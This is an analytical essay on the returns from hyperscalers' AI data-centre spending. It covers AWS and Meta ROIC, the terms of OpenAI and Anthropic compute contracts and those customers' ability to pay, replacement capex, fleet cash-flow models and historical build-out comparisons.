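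The reported assets can also be too high, because they include equipment that Amazon has received but not yet paid for, which its suppliers are financing for now. The value of this equipment rose by $10.2 billion across the company in 2025. If the whole increase belonged to AWS, excluding it would raise the incremental ROIC from 21% to about 24%.

The simplest way to handle half-finished buildings is to calculate ROIC with and without them. A large gap between the two figures means that the company's future return depends heavily on projects that are not yet earning anything.

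### Why Meta is harder to judge

Meta mostly uses its AI equipment itself, to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, select advertisements and develop its own models. It therefore has no large cloud segment whose revenue an analyst can compare with the cost of the servers. If the equipment earns a good return, most of the benefit comes as higher advertising revenue.

Suppose an advertising company adds $80 billion of capital, and its yearly revenue then rises by $40 billion at an incremental margin of 60%. The difficulty is deciding how much of that extra revenue would have come without the investment.

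| Share of the added revenue that is due to AI | Added profit after 20% tax | Return on the $80bn |
|---|---|---|
| All | $19.2bn | 24% |
| Half | $9.6bn | 12% |
| A quarter | $4.8bn | 6% |

The accounts would be identical in all three rows. To help estimate the share, Meta can show some users the results of a new model and others those of the old one. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments, and adding up the gains from many small tests can exaggerate the total.

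The true return could also be higher than the reported growth suggests. If Meta would have lost users and advertisers to rivals without better AI, some of its investment protected existing revenue. Incremental ROIC does not include this benefit, because retained revenue does not count as growth.

beelicapital sees Meta's position as an advantage and says it owns more of Meta than of Alphabet. It argues that a cloud company depends on other businesses wanting to rent its computing, and that competition could drive down the price if demand for AI weakens. Meta does not have to find tenants for servers that improve its own advertising. But it also has no signed contracts or market rents to show what those servers are worth, so its investors have to rely more heavily on management's account of the results.

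## Long contracts and the customers behind them

Amazon and Microsoft, unlike Meta, have signed customer contracts for much of their AI equipment. If a contract fixes the price and lasts as long as the equipment, the owner knows its revenue in advance, and the customer bears the loss if computing becomes cheaper.

Suppose the example's $100 of servers bring in $33.3 a year at first, but prices drop at the end of year two, so a new customer would bring in only $15 a year. The drop costs someone $73.3 over the remaining four years. The table compares four contracts the owner might have signed at the start. In the third, the customer demands a lower price at the start of year three, and the two sides settle halfway, at about $24 a year.

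| Contract | Total cash over six years | Loss borne by the customer | Loss borne by the owner | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed every year | $126.7 | $0 | $73.3 | 9% |
| Ends after year three | $145.0 | $18.3 | $55.0 | 14% |
| Five years, renegotiated in year three | $154.2 | $27.5 | $45.8 | 16% |
| Five years, paid in full | $181.7 | $55.0 | $18.3 | 22% |

The renegotiated five-year contract is worth little more than a three-year one. The owner might still accept it, since $24 from a struggling customer is better than $15 from a new one. The owner could also ask for something in return, such as a sixth year at $24, which would make the IRR 17.5%.

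In exchange for this protection, the owner gives up any gain from rising prices. The customer has most reason to escape the contract when market prices fall below the contract price, which is when the owner needs it. Financiers call this wrong-way risk. It is high with AI developers because a slump in demand for AI services could reduce the price of computing and the developers' ability to pay for it at the same time.

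### How long the contracts run

Jassy's statement about five-year terms, in StatementDog's transcript, applies to most of the AI capacity that customers are contracting for "these days", not to everything Amazon has installed. AWS's backlog grew from $496 billion at the end of June to $578 billion at the end of September. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026), the contracts have 6.1 years left on average, weighted by value. Spread evenly over that period, the backlog would come to about $95 billion a year, roughly half of AWS's current revenue, though the timing depends on what customers use and when Amazon delivers it.

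Contracts may not cover each server for its whole life, even though an average of 6.1 years is longer than the useful life of most servers, because the term starts before the servers arrive. If a customer signs for seven years and the servers enter service after two, the contract covers only five years of their use. Some contracts also outlast the equipment. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs to April 2036, so Amazon will probably have to replace servers during the contract, at whatever they cost then.

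Microsoft's average is much shorter. In October 2025 its commercial backlog was $392 billion, with an average duration of about two years, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). On a January 2026 call, the analyst Mark Moerdler pointed out that Microsoft depreciates servers over six years while its backlog averaged two and a half (Microsoft, 2026). Hood answered that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were "already contracted for most of their useful life", then added that the largest customers had bought the entire useful life.

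Both figures can be right. Microsoft's backlog includes office software, which customers typically buy on three-year contracts, as well as cloud computing. If two-thirds of a backlog has one year left and the rest has four, the average is two years. Partly used contracts also lower the average. A company that signs the same amount of five-year business every year will have a backlog with an average of about 3.3 years left.

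OpenAI's extra $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's Azure cloud gives a rough test. It was the main reason Microsoft's backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion by the end of December. If the original $392 billion still averaged two years, the added $233 billion averaged about 3.3 years. That seems short for contracts meant to last as long as a GPU, but Microsoft may be measuring the average wait until it earns the revenue. If it earns the revenue evenly, that wait is half the contract's length, so 3.3 years would fit a contract of about six and a half years.

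Hood's answer does not cover the GPUs Microsoft keeps for itself. She said on the same call that new chips go first to Microsoft's own products, then to research, and that Azure customers get the rest. No outside customer has promised to pay for six years for the chips used in products and research.

### Two customers owe most of it

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts every signed contract for AI computing at its headline value, including amounts that are only upper limits. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, accounts for $730.4 billion and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for $671.5 billion. Microsoft is the third-largest buyer, at $70.9 billion. Oracle, one of the sellers, has about $300 billion of contracts, all from OpenAI.

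| Backlog | Total | Due from OpenAI | Due from Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2025 | $625bn | about 45% | about 5% | about half |
| Amazon, September 2026 | $578bn | — | at least 19% | up to 43% |

Microsoft reported the 45% itself. The figure for Anthropic's share of Microsoft's backlog assumes that the backlog included all of the $30 billion that Anthropic promised in November 2025. The 43% for Amazon is based on the $248 billion that AIStockWire counts for the two developers together, and is too high if some of that is not a firm commitment.

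When an analyst asked about the exposure to OpenAI, Hood replied that the other 55% of the backlog, about $350 billion, was larger and more varied than most competitors' entire backlogs. That part had grown by a healthy 28% in a year, but OpenAI supplied about three-quarters of the total backlog's growth. Without Anthropic's $30 billion, the non-OpenAI part would have grown by only about 17%.

### Which terms are public

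A take-or-pay contract obliges the customer to pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less. Anthropic disclosed several of these contracts when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums from the amended filing.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 – July 2033 | $16.5bn |
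| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 – April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 – June 2033 | $6.7bn |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, so Microsoft could lose the revenue from a data centre that is late.

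AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, about two-thirds of the total, and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. A contract with a large headline value can still be a very weak commitment. An agreement for computing at SpaceX's Colossus data centre is worth up to $45 billion, but InterCapital notes that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. In the worked example, such a contract would protect the owner no better than one renewed every year.

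Much less is known about OpenAI, which has made no public filing of its own. Most of its contracts by value have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of Microsoft's or Oracle's backlog OpenAI could legally cancel.

Neither developer's prices are public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes 33 documents that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. They include a chip lease and several financing agreements, with the chip prices blacked out, but Rijo's list contains no cloud service contract. Amazon can't raise the price of existing agreements when components become more expensive, but it is unknown whether any large customer can demand a lower price when better chips arrive. A clause allowing this would return much of the risk of falling prices to Amazon, even in a contract that nobody could cancel.

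### Whether they can pay

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, 47% more than in the second. Its computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, or 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. Sean calculates that the company's cash, short-term investments and unused credit came to about $147 billion, roughly twice what it owes for computing over the following year, so a default in the near future looks unlikely.

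Anthropic's commitments will be harder to pay in later years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months to September 2027, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. From then until the end of 2030, payments would average about $117 billion a year. If Anthropic still spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, it would need about $200 billion of yearly revenue, three times its third-quarter rate.

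Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary widely. Parekh gave $517 billion in September, and Forlini (2026) used a higher figure in October in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Some totals cover only cloud services, while others include leased chips. Anthropic has also kept signing contracts.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. A five-year contract moves the risk of falling demand from Amazon to Anthropic, which has so far passed very little of it on to its customers. It is offering them discounts in return for fixed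 multi-year spending, which would shift more of the risk to them.

According to Kahn's figures, Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of the year included $2.4 billion to serve customers and $9.7 billion for research and development. About four-fifths of this spending was therefore a bet on future models. A company short of money would normally cut research first, but Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments if it did.

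The evidence on OpenAI comes mostly from press reports. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites The Information's figures of about $5.7 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around minus 122%, which implies a loss of about $7 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, according to Your AI Reference (2026). That would cover more than four years of losses at that rate, but losses may grow as more of its computing contracts begin.

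In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the $70 billion or so that investors had heard a few weeks earlier. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Oracle's shares fell 6% and CoreWeave's 8% that day. Most of the gap arose because Anthropic counts sales of its models through cloud companies and OpenAI doesn't, so investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make the two comparable. OpenAI's computing contracts are worth about 15 times its annualised revenue on the lower figure and about 10 times on the higher one, which is the same ratio as Anthropic's.

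### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Several suppliers own part of the companies that owe them money. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $100 of servers for an AI developer and also buys $50 of the developer's shares. The developer uses the $50 to pay to use the servers. After eighteen months, the servers appear to have earned back half their cost, but the hyperscaler has received only its own money back.

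Investing in a customer increases both the hyperscaler's possible gain and its possible loss. If the developer finds enough paying customers, the later payments are new money and the hyperscaler may profit from the shares too. If the developer fails after two years and the servers bring in $15 a year from then on, the servers alone still return 9%. But the shares are worthless, so the hyperscaler has paid out $150 in total and received $127.

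The next table compares recent investments in Anthropic with its minimum payments to the same companies. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the investments by Amazon and Microsoft, and Rijo gives Google's. The table excludes earlier investments.

| Supplier | Investment | Anthropic's minimum payments | Investment as share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | up to $25bn | $110.0bn | 23% |
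| Google | $30bn that depends on targets | $121.3bn | 25% |
| Microsoft | up to $5bn | $44.9bn | 11% |

The suppliers' money could therefore cover at most a quarter of the payments, and Anthropic must get the rest from customers and other investors. That share is significant, but too small to support the claim that the revenue is only the suppliers' own cash coming back. Amazon is more exposed once OpenAI is included. It could invest up to $75 billion in the two developers, compared with the $248 billion of contracts that AIStockWire counts.

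The conditions on the funding add to the risk. Google can make its $30 billion depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, and $20 billion of Amazon's funding depends on milestones. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, it could lose some of this money just when it needed help with its computing bills. The suppliers would have little say in what it did next, since its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

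The chip company Broadcom has gone further by agreeing to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid nothing on the notes for five years, each $100 of rent they covered would become a debt of about $156.

OpenAI's accounts show how much money can flow between related companies. Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion of total costs.

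### Why gains on the stakes don't belong in ROIC

The value of these stakes fluctuates far more than cloud profits do. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses reduced its other income by $4.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. In the next quarter, OpenAI reorganised, and a gain on the stake lifted Microsoft's other income to $10 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) recorded $15.6 billion of non-operating income, up from $2.8 billion a year earlier, mostly because its Anthropic shares had risen in value.

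Adding Amazon's $15.6 billion profit on the shares to AWS's profit for that quarter would raise AWS's annualised after-tax ROIC from 15.4% to about 32%, although customers had paid nothing more. The capital in the calculation excludes the shares, so the profit should exclude gains on them too. An analyst who wants to count the stakes should treat them as a separate investment, with their own cost and return, and include any losses.

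Counting both Amazon's stake in Anthropic and Anthropic's payments for Amazon's servers also risks counting the same good news twice. The stake is valuable because investors expect Anthropic to grow, and the same growth would allow Anthropic to pay for the servers. If the growth stopped, Amazon would lose on both the stake and the servers.

### If a large customer failed

Supporters reply that the hyperscalers could easily find other customers. They point to AWS, which has already sold most of its 2027 capacity, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026). Millward reports that Jassy told investors in October that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it, and that Amazon could already see large deals into 2029.

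When Anthropic no longer wanted some H200s, SpaceX offered them at 23% below the market rate, which suggests what a replacement customer might pay. If a customer failed after two years and the yearly cash from the example's servers fell by 23%, the servers' IRR would be about 19%, or about 15% if they also stood idle for six months. Both returns would be tolerable, so losing one customer in a shortage is a much smaller threat than the $15-a-year case in the first table.

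The reply is weaker for the largest customers, because they are causing much of the shortage. If OpenAI stopped paying, its suppliers would all look for new tenants at once, and the remaining customers would no longer be competing with OpenAI for capacity. Anthropic is a more manageable risk if we consider only Amazon, since Anthropic's minimum payments average about 6% of AWS's current yearly revenue, though it may be spending more than the minimum.

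Nadella addressed concentration on Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, saying the company turns away demand that is too concentrated in one customer, place or type of equipment. The OpenAI contract announced the day before makes this hard to accept at face value. Microsoft does report its backlog after reserves, but Hood didn't say how large the reserves were.

Demand is spreading to other businesses. Spending by Fortune 500 companies on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers AI models from several developers, rose nearly sevenfold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle almost all work within two or three years, which would make AWS less dependent on any one developer. Some of the Bedrock spending still pays for Anthropic's models, so not all of it is a separate source of demand. Dario Maisto, an analyst quoted in Computer Weekly's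 *Microsoft has already contracted GPUs to balance costs*, thought in January that cloud customers were becoming more careful about what they bought.

The AI developers' revenue growth is a better reason for confidence. Hood said in October 2025 that demand was rising faster than Microsoft had expected, and it has risen much further since. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its average yearly minimum payment to Microsoft equals three-quarters of the 2025 figure but a tenth of the 2026 one. At that rate of growth, commitments that looked reckless when Anthropic signed them can become affordable within a year.

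Anthropic expects its growth to slow and warns that it may have to cut prices. Its computing costs rose by 77% in the third quarter, faster than its revenue. PitchBook (2026) calculated in the second quarter that Anthropic had used $126.8 billion of capital and that its cumulative free cash flow was not yet positive. Anthropic's record is good evidence that it can pay in 2027, but doesn't show whether it will pay in 2031, near the end of a five-year contract that starts now.

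A customer that pays in full may still not renew its contract. Forlini reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. If it moves its work there when its contracts end, the hyperscalers will need to find other customers for servers that are by then five or six years old.

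## Replacement spending and free cash flow

When servers become too old to rent out, their owner has to replace them or leave the building empty. Jassy told investors in July, according to StatementDog's transcript, that each data centre should hold at least five or six successive sets of servers, and that the later sets would earn more because the building is already paid for. But Amazon would have to buy new servers each time just to keep its revenue from falling.

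### The second set of servers

In the earlier example, $100 of servers in a $50 building bring in $33.3 a year for six years. Suppose the company then puts another $100 of servers in the same building. These might also bring in $33.3 a year, or a fifth less ($26.7).

| | First set and building | Second set, same cash | Second set, a fifth less cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlay | $150 | $100 | $100 |
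| Cash over six years | $200 | $200 | $160 |
| Surplus | $50 | $100 | $60 |
| IRR | 8.9% | 24.3% | 15.3% |

Jassy is right that later sets do better. Even if the second set brings in a fifth less cash, it leaves a larger surplus than the first on a smaller outlay. But part of the improvement comes from charging the whole building to the first set. If the building is still worth $30 after twelve years, the building and both sets together have an IRR of 13.9%, or 11.9% if the second set brings in a fifth less. The first set alone returns 13.5% if the building keeps $40 of its value. The building is worth $40 only because the company can reuse it, so adding the benefit of reuse to that value would count it twice.

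A continuing decline hurts returns more. If each set of servers brings in 20% less cash than the one before, the third brings in $21.3 a year per $100 spent and returns 7.5%. A company with a 10% cost of capital would stop after two sets, with eighteen years of the building's life left. It would buy a fifth set only if the cash from each new $100 of servers fell by no more than about 9% from one set to the next.

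### Fitting new servers into an old building

The land and the shell should last for all five or six sets of servers. Power and cooling equipment, which accounts for $30 of the $50 building in the earlier breakdown, lasts only fifteen years. Replacing it once, before the third set of servers, lowers the IRR on the building and five sets from 14.4% to 13.6%.

The owner may have to replace power and cooling equipment sooner if new servers have different requirements. Blackwell racks, for example, need liquid cooling and about three times as much power as H100 racks. A hall designed for the older racks has enough electricity for about a third as many of the new ones, so it runs out of power before floor space. The owner has to bring more power to each rack and install pipes, pumps and heat exchangers.

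The next table assumes that every set after the first needs a refit and brings in $33.3 a year.

| Refit before each new set | IRR on a later set | IRR on the building and five sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 14.4% |
| $10 | 20.3% | 13.4% |
| $30 (all new power and cooling) | 13.9% | 11.3% |

Even with the most expensive refits, the whole project still returns more than a 10% cost of capital, because most of the refits are many years away. They do more to weaken the claim that later sets of equipment earn much more than the first. Refits also take time, and on the earlier figures, leaving a building empty for six months costs the owner about $3 more.

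A company can limit the expense by installing liquid cooling from the start, which most new AI buildings will need anyway. The halls most at risk are those designed for ordinary servers or for the first wave of AI chips. But a building's main limit is usually its power supply, so if the next servers used the same amount of electricity but cost $150 and brought in $50 a year, the building would support 50% more profit.

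### How much of the spending is replacement

Replacement capex maintains a company's revenue, and growth capex increases it. Only growth capex needs new buildings. Companies don't report the two separately, so outsiders have to estimate the split.

Research Affiliates estimates that more than half of the $650 billion that analysts expected the four largest hyperscalers to spend in 2026 replaces obsolete hardware. It assumes a hardware life of about three years, as in its work on H100 rents, which makes net additions about $215 billion, or a third of the total. Net additions fall to $125 billion with a two-year life, and even with a seven-year life they are less than 60% of spending.

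These figures are consistent with a company writing off everything it buys in equal parts over the assumed life, starting in the year of purchase. On that method, they imply capex of about $400 billion in 2025 and $255 billion in 2024, and the firm gives $175 billion for 2023. The table applies the same method to longer lives, using round numbers for capex of $150 billion in 2022 and $125 billion in 2021. The last column assumes that a third of capex went on buildings that last 25 years.

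| Assumed life of the hardware | Net additions in 2026 | Replacement share | Replacement share with buildings separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $125bn | 81% | 58% |
| 3 years | $215bn | 67% | 48% |
| 4 years | $280bn | 57% | 42% |
| 5 years | $324bn | 50% | 37% |
| 6 years | $358bn | 45% | 34% |

The "more than half" figure therefore holds only if equipment lasts less than five years and a data centre's walls and transformers are assumed to need replacing as often as its chips. If buildings are counted separately, the replacement share is a little under half even with a three-year equipment life, and about a third with the six-year life that Alphabet uses for its servers.

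Another weakness of the method is that it measures the value the hardware loses rather than what the companies spend on replacements. It counts a third of the cost of servers bought in 2026 as replacement spending that same year, although those servers are new. If hardware lasted three years, the machines due for replacement in 2026 would be those bought in 2023, which cost roughly $117 billion, or 18% of 2026 capex.

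Research Affiliates could fairly reply that the loss of value is a real cost even if the replacement spending comes later. The four companies' 2026 plans include roughly $490 billion of equipment, all of which will need replacing in about 2032 if it lasts six years. That is more than their total capital spending in 2025, and spending it again would only maintain their capacity.

The companies' own accounts imply much less replacement so far. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's depreciation in the third quarter of 2026 at $8.4 billion, or 16% of its capex. At AWS, depreciation was 22% of the property and equipment added in 2025. These shares are low partly because much of the new equipment is not yet in service, and they will rise even if growth continues.

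### Cash flow as a fleet grows and settles

The next model is of a new cloud business that buys servers at the start of each year. Purchases grow by 50% a year until year four and then stay level. The servers bring in a third of their cost each year for six years. Every $100 of servers added to the fleet also requires $50 of new buildings, but replacements go into existing ones.

| Year | Servers bought | Of which replacements | New buildings | Cash from servers | Free cash flow | Running total |
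|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $50 | $33 | −$117 | −$117 |
| 2 | $150 | $0 | $75 | $83 | −$142 | −$258 |
| 3 | $225 | $0 | $113 | $158 | −$179 | −$438 |
| 4 | $338 | $0 | $169 | $271 | −$235 | −$673 |
| 5 | $338 | $0 | $169 | $383 | −$123 | −$796 |
| 6 | $338 | $0 | $169 | $496 | −$10 | −$806 |
| 7 | $338 | $100 | $119 | $575 | $119 | −$688 |
| 8 | $338 | $150 | $94 | $638 | $206 | −$481 |
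| 9 | $338 | $225 | $56 | $675 | $281 | −$200 |
| 10 | $338 | $338 | $0 | $675 | $338 | $138 |

Every set of servers pays for itself in three years, but the business as a whole takes ten years to return its owners' money. Free cash flow falls while purchases grow by 50% a year, starts to recover as soon as they level off, and turns positive three years later. The company has less to build each year as more of its purchases are replacements. Amazon's April letter describes the cash flow from such investments as "cumulatively quite attractive a couple years after being in service". That is a little early even for a single set of servers, which on Jassy's figures has not paid for itself after two years.

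From year ten, the company spends half of its $675 on new servers, however long it has been in business. The share it keeps is

1 − payback period ÷ life of the servers.

With a three-year payback, the company keeps 50% of its cash after paying for replacements if servers last six years, 40% if they last five, 25% if they last four and nothing if they last three. The mature business's free cash flow is also sensitive to prices. If lower prices cut the cash from each $100 of servers by a fifth, total cash falls to $540 but replacements still cost $338, so free cash flow falls by 40%, to about $203.

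If the company in the model never stops growing, its free cash flow is positive only when its purchases grow by less than about 20% a year. Analysts don't expect growth that slow soon. Melissa Otto of the data company Visible Alpha puts spending on technology infrastructure at $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, a rise of about 52% (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

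### Cash flow at the four companies

| Company | Period | Free cash flow | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | −$42.4bn | $14.8bn |
| Alphabet | Year to September 2026 | $19.7bn | about $73bn |
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | −$9.1bn | $24.5bn |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | −$2.1bn | $10.6bn |

Amazon's figures look like the early years of the model. Amazon reported that its cash from operations rose by 29% to $168.3 billion in the year to September, while its net purchases of property and equipment rose by 82% to about $211 billion. If cash from operations grows by another 29%, it will reach about $217 billion, slightly less than the $220 billion Amazon plans to spend in 2026. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, so free cash flow will probably stay negative that year unless cash from operations grows even faster.

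Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. Amazon's cash capex was $43.2 billion in the first quarter (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026) and $75.9 billion in the third (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026). That leaves about $101 billion of the planned $220 billion for the second and fourth quarters together. If Amazon spent at least as much in the second quarter as in the first, it has to cut spending to $58 billion or less in the fourth to stay within its plan.

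Alphabet's free cash flow fell because capex more than doubled from a year earlier and cash from operations dropped 13%, even though operating profit rose 30%. Rijo attributes the drop in operating cash mainly to working capital, such as inventory and unpaid customer bills, which absorbed $17.4 billion after supplying $3.8 billion a year before. Without that swing of about $21 billion, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. In the quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling notes and $12.4 billion by selling shares, which slightly reduced existing shareholders' stake in the company. It is still profitable but has stopped returning cash to shareholders through buybacks.

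Meta's capex rose by $15.5 billion from a year earlier, and its free cash flow fell by $12.7 billion. The results also included a $10 billion legal charge, but the rise in capex is large enough to explain the fall in free cash flow.

Leasing makes Microsoft hard to compare with the others. Its capex includes finance leases, but its free cash flow subtracts only the property and equipment it pays for in cash. Free cash flow fell from $25.7 billion in the September 2025 quarter to $5.9 billion in the next, partly because Microsoft leased less and bought more, as Hood explained on the January 2026 call. A company that leases its buildings can report higher free cash flow than one that buys them, while still owing rent for fifteen years.

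In *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, Saxena (2026) reports that Jim Fontanelli of the research firm Arete forecasts the four companies will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses generate. That total looks low, because if it covers 2026 to 2028, this year's plans leave only a little over $1 trillion for the next two years, and yearly spending would have to fall by about a quarter. Higher spending would widen the gap unless the new data centres bring in more cash, which they should if Jassy is right.

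### The first cloud build-out

Jassy defends the negative cash flow by saying that Amazon has been through it before and liked the results. We can check this against Amazon's annual reports. The last row of the table shows a rough pre-tax cash flow, which is operating profit plus depreciation, minus new property and equipment, including leased equipment.

| AWS | 2014 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
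| Revenue | $4.6bn | $12.2bn | $128.7bn |
| Operating margin | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Property and equipment added, as share of revenue | 92% | 42% | 75% |
| Rough cash flow | −$2.2bn | +$1.4bn | −$29.4bn |

AWS offers an encouraging precedent. In 2014, it was less profitable than it is now and spent more relative to its revenue, yet two years later it was generating cash. The improvement was uneven, as additions to property and equipment rose by more than three-quarters in 2017. But by 2023, AWS had a return on capital of about 18%, and in 2024 Amazon as a whole had free cash flow of $38.2 billion.

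AWS's ratio of property and equipment additions to revenue fell between 2014 and 2016 because its revenue grew by 163% while its yearly additions grew by only 21%. Revenue has not yet started to outpace additions in this way again. If AWS grows as fast as Amazon expects in 2027 and 2028, its revenue will rise from $184 billion a year to about $360 billion. To match the 2016 ratio, AWS would then have to limit additions to about $150 billion a year, which is less than its likely share of Amazon's spending in 2026.

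AWS doesn't need to match that ratio, because its margins are much higher now. Its operating profit and depreciation together equal about 58% of revenue, so at $360 billion of revenue it could put about $209 billion a year into capital spending and still break even on free cash flow before tax. If AWS's share of the 2026 plan is about $165 billion, its spending can rise by roughly a quarter over two years. On these figures, a repeat of the first wave is possible, but only if Amazon's spending growth slows soon while revenue keeps growing at 40%.

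The first wave was also much smaller. Amazon's other businesses could easily cover a loss of $2 billion, and a mistake would have cost shareholders little. Early success in cloud computing is weak evidence of how returns hold up when several companies of similar size build at once.

### The telecoms build-out of the late 1990s

Research Affiliates instead compares AI spending with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when each company laid fibre-optic cable so as not to fall behind its rivals. Each had good reason to build, but together they added so much capacity that prices collapsed and investors took the losses. The firm thinks AI spending could end the same way, since Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each have a valuable business to protect and may see underinvesting as more dangerous than overinvesting.

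Supporters of the spending can point out that a glut of servers would shrink much faster than a glut of fibre, which lasts for decades. In a steady fleet of servers that each last six years, a sixth retire each year, so if companies stopped buying, capacity would fall by 30% in less than two years. The same fall would take nine years with assets that last thirty.

The hyperscalers' fleets are young, so they would shrink slowly through retirements. If purchases stopped after growing by 50% a year, only 5% of the servers would retire in the first year and 7% in the second, and the fleet would take more than three years to shrink by 30%. Most owners would keep their machines running in the meantime, because rents can fall a long way before they stop covering the running costs.

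Short lives reduce the loss from a price collapse only modestly. Suppose two assets each cost $100 and return exactly 10%, one over six years and the other over thirty. After two years, the cash each generates falls permanently by half. The thirty-year asset loses $49 of its value and the six-year asset loses $36, because the six-year asset's owner has already recovered more of the purchase price. Fibre owners still had usable cable when demand caught up, whereas servers bought five years too early are nearly worthless by the time they are needed, although the building is not.

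The industries also differ in who is paying. The hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses, so they can survive a long period of low returns. These profits may also prolong a glut, since none of the hyperscalers would be forced to stop spending.

### Who keeps the savings from better chips

Each new generation of servers produces more computing for the same money. Even if customers get the whole saving through lower prices, the return on new servers needn't fall. Suppose the next $100 of servers does twice as much work as the last $100. In the table, cash after running costs is assumed to move in line with the price of computing.

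| Fall in the price of computing | Yearly cash from $100 of new servers | IRR on new servers | Yearly cash from $100 of old servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $66.7 | 63% | $33.3 |
| 25% | $50.0 | 44.5% | $25.0 |
| 50% | $33.3 | 24.3% | $16.7 |
| 60% | $26.7 | 15.3% | $13.3 |
| 66% | $23.0 | 10% | $11.5 |

A second set of servers therefore earns the same as the first if prices fall exactly as fast as the cost of computing. Jassy doesn't have to assume that Amazon keeps any of the savings. The case with a fifth less cash requires prices to fall by 60% while costs halve. In either case, owners of old servers earn less from them unless a contract fixes the price they charge.

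The 24.3% return also assumes that competitors won't add enough capacity to push prices down, which is harder to defend. At a 10% cost of capital, a newcomer that must pay for both servers and a building needs about $28.3 a year for each $100 of servers. If newcomers could get all the chips, power and customers they wanted, they would keep building until prices fell to that level. A hyperscaler with an old building would then earn about 17.5% on its servers, which is still a very good return. But if demand stopped growing and nobody needed new buildings, prices could fall to the $23 that covers only the servers, and customers would get the benefit of the building already being paid for.

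In the fleet model, those two prices would reduce the mature company's free cash flow from $338 a year to about $235 and $127, respectively. Competition could therefore reduce the cash the build-out is supposed to produce by well over half, even if demand for AI holds up.

So far, AWS has passed some savings on to customers and kept a lot for itself. 鲍 reports that customers who used Amazon's own chips saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4% of AWS's revenue for the quarter, although the figure depends on what Amazon compared its chips with. AWS's operating margin rose to 39% in the same quarter, so the savings did not come out of its profits. A shortage of computing makes it easy for AWS to keep savings, since a customer with no alternative can't demand a lower price.

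The hyperscalers are themselves making competition easier. 鲍 also reports that Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, and Google already sells complete systems built around its TPUs. Those sales bring in revenue without tying up capital in data centres. They also give smaller cloud companies an alternative to Nvidia, and perhaps a cheaper way to compete with AWS and Google Cloud.

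Research Affiliates lists four conditions for the spending to build lasting value: demand has to outpace obsolescence, prices have to cover the full cost, power has to become easier to get, and competition has to ease. It argues that if even one condition fails, much of the capex could end up only replacing old equipment. This seems too strict, because scarce power slows expansion but also keeps newcomers out and supports the price of capacity that companies already have.

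The firm's evidence that prices are too low is also weaker than it looks, because it is based on losses at AI developers such as OpenAI. A developer can lose money on research while paying its cloud supplier a profitable price, as AWS's margins suggest. The condition about competition is the most serious of the four, and it is hard to test before the shortage ends.
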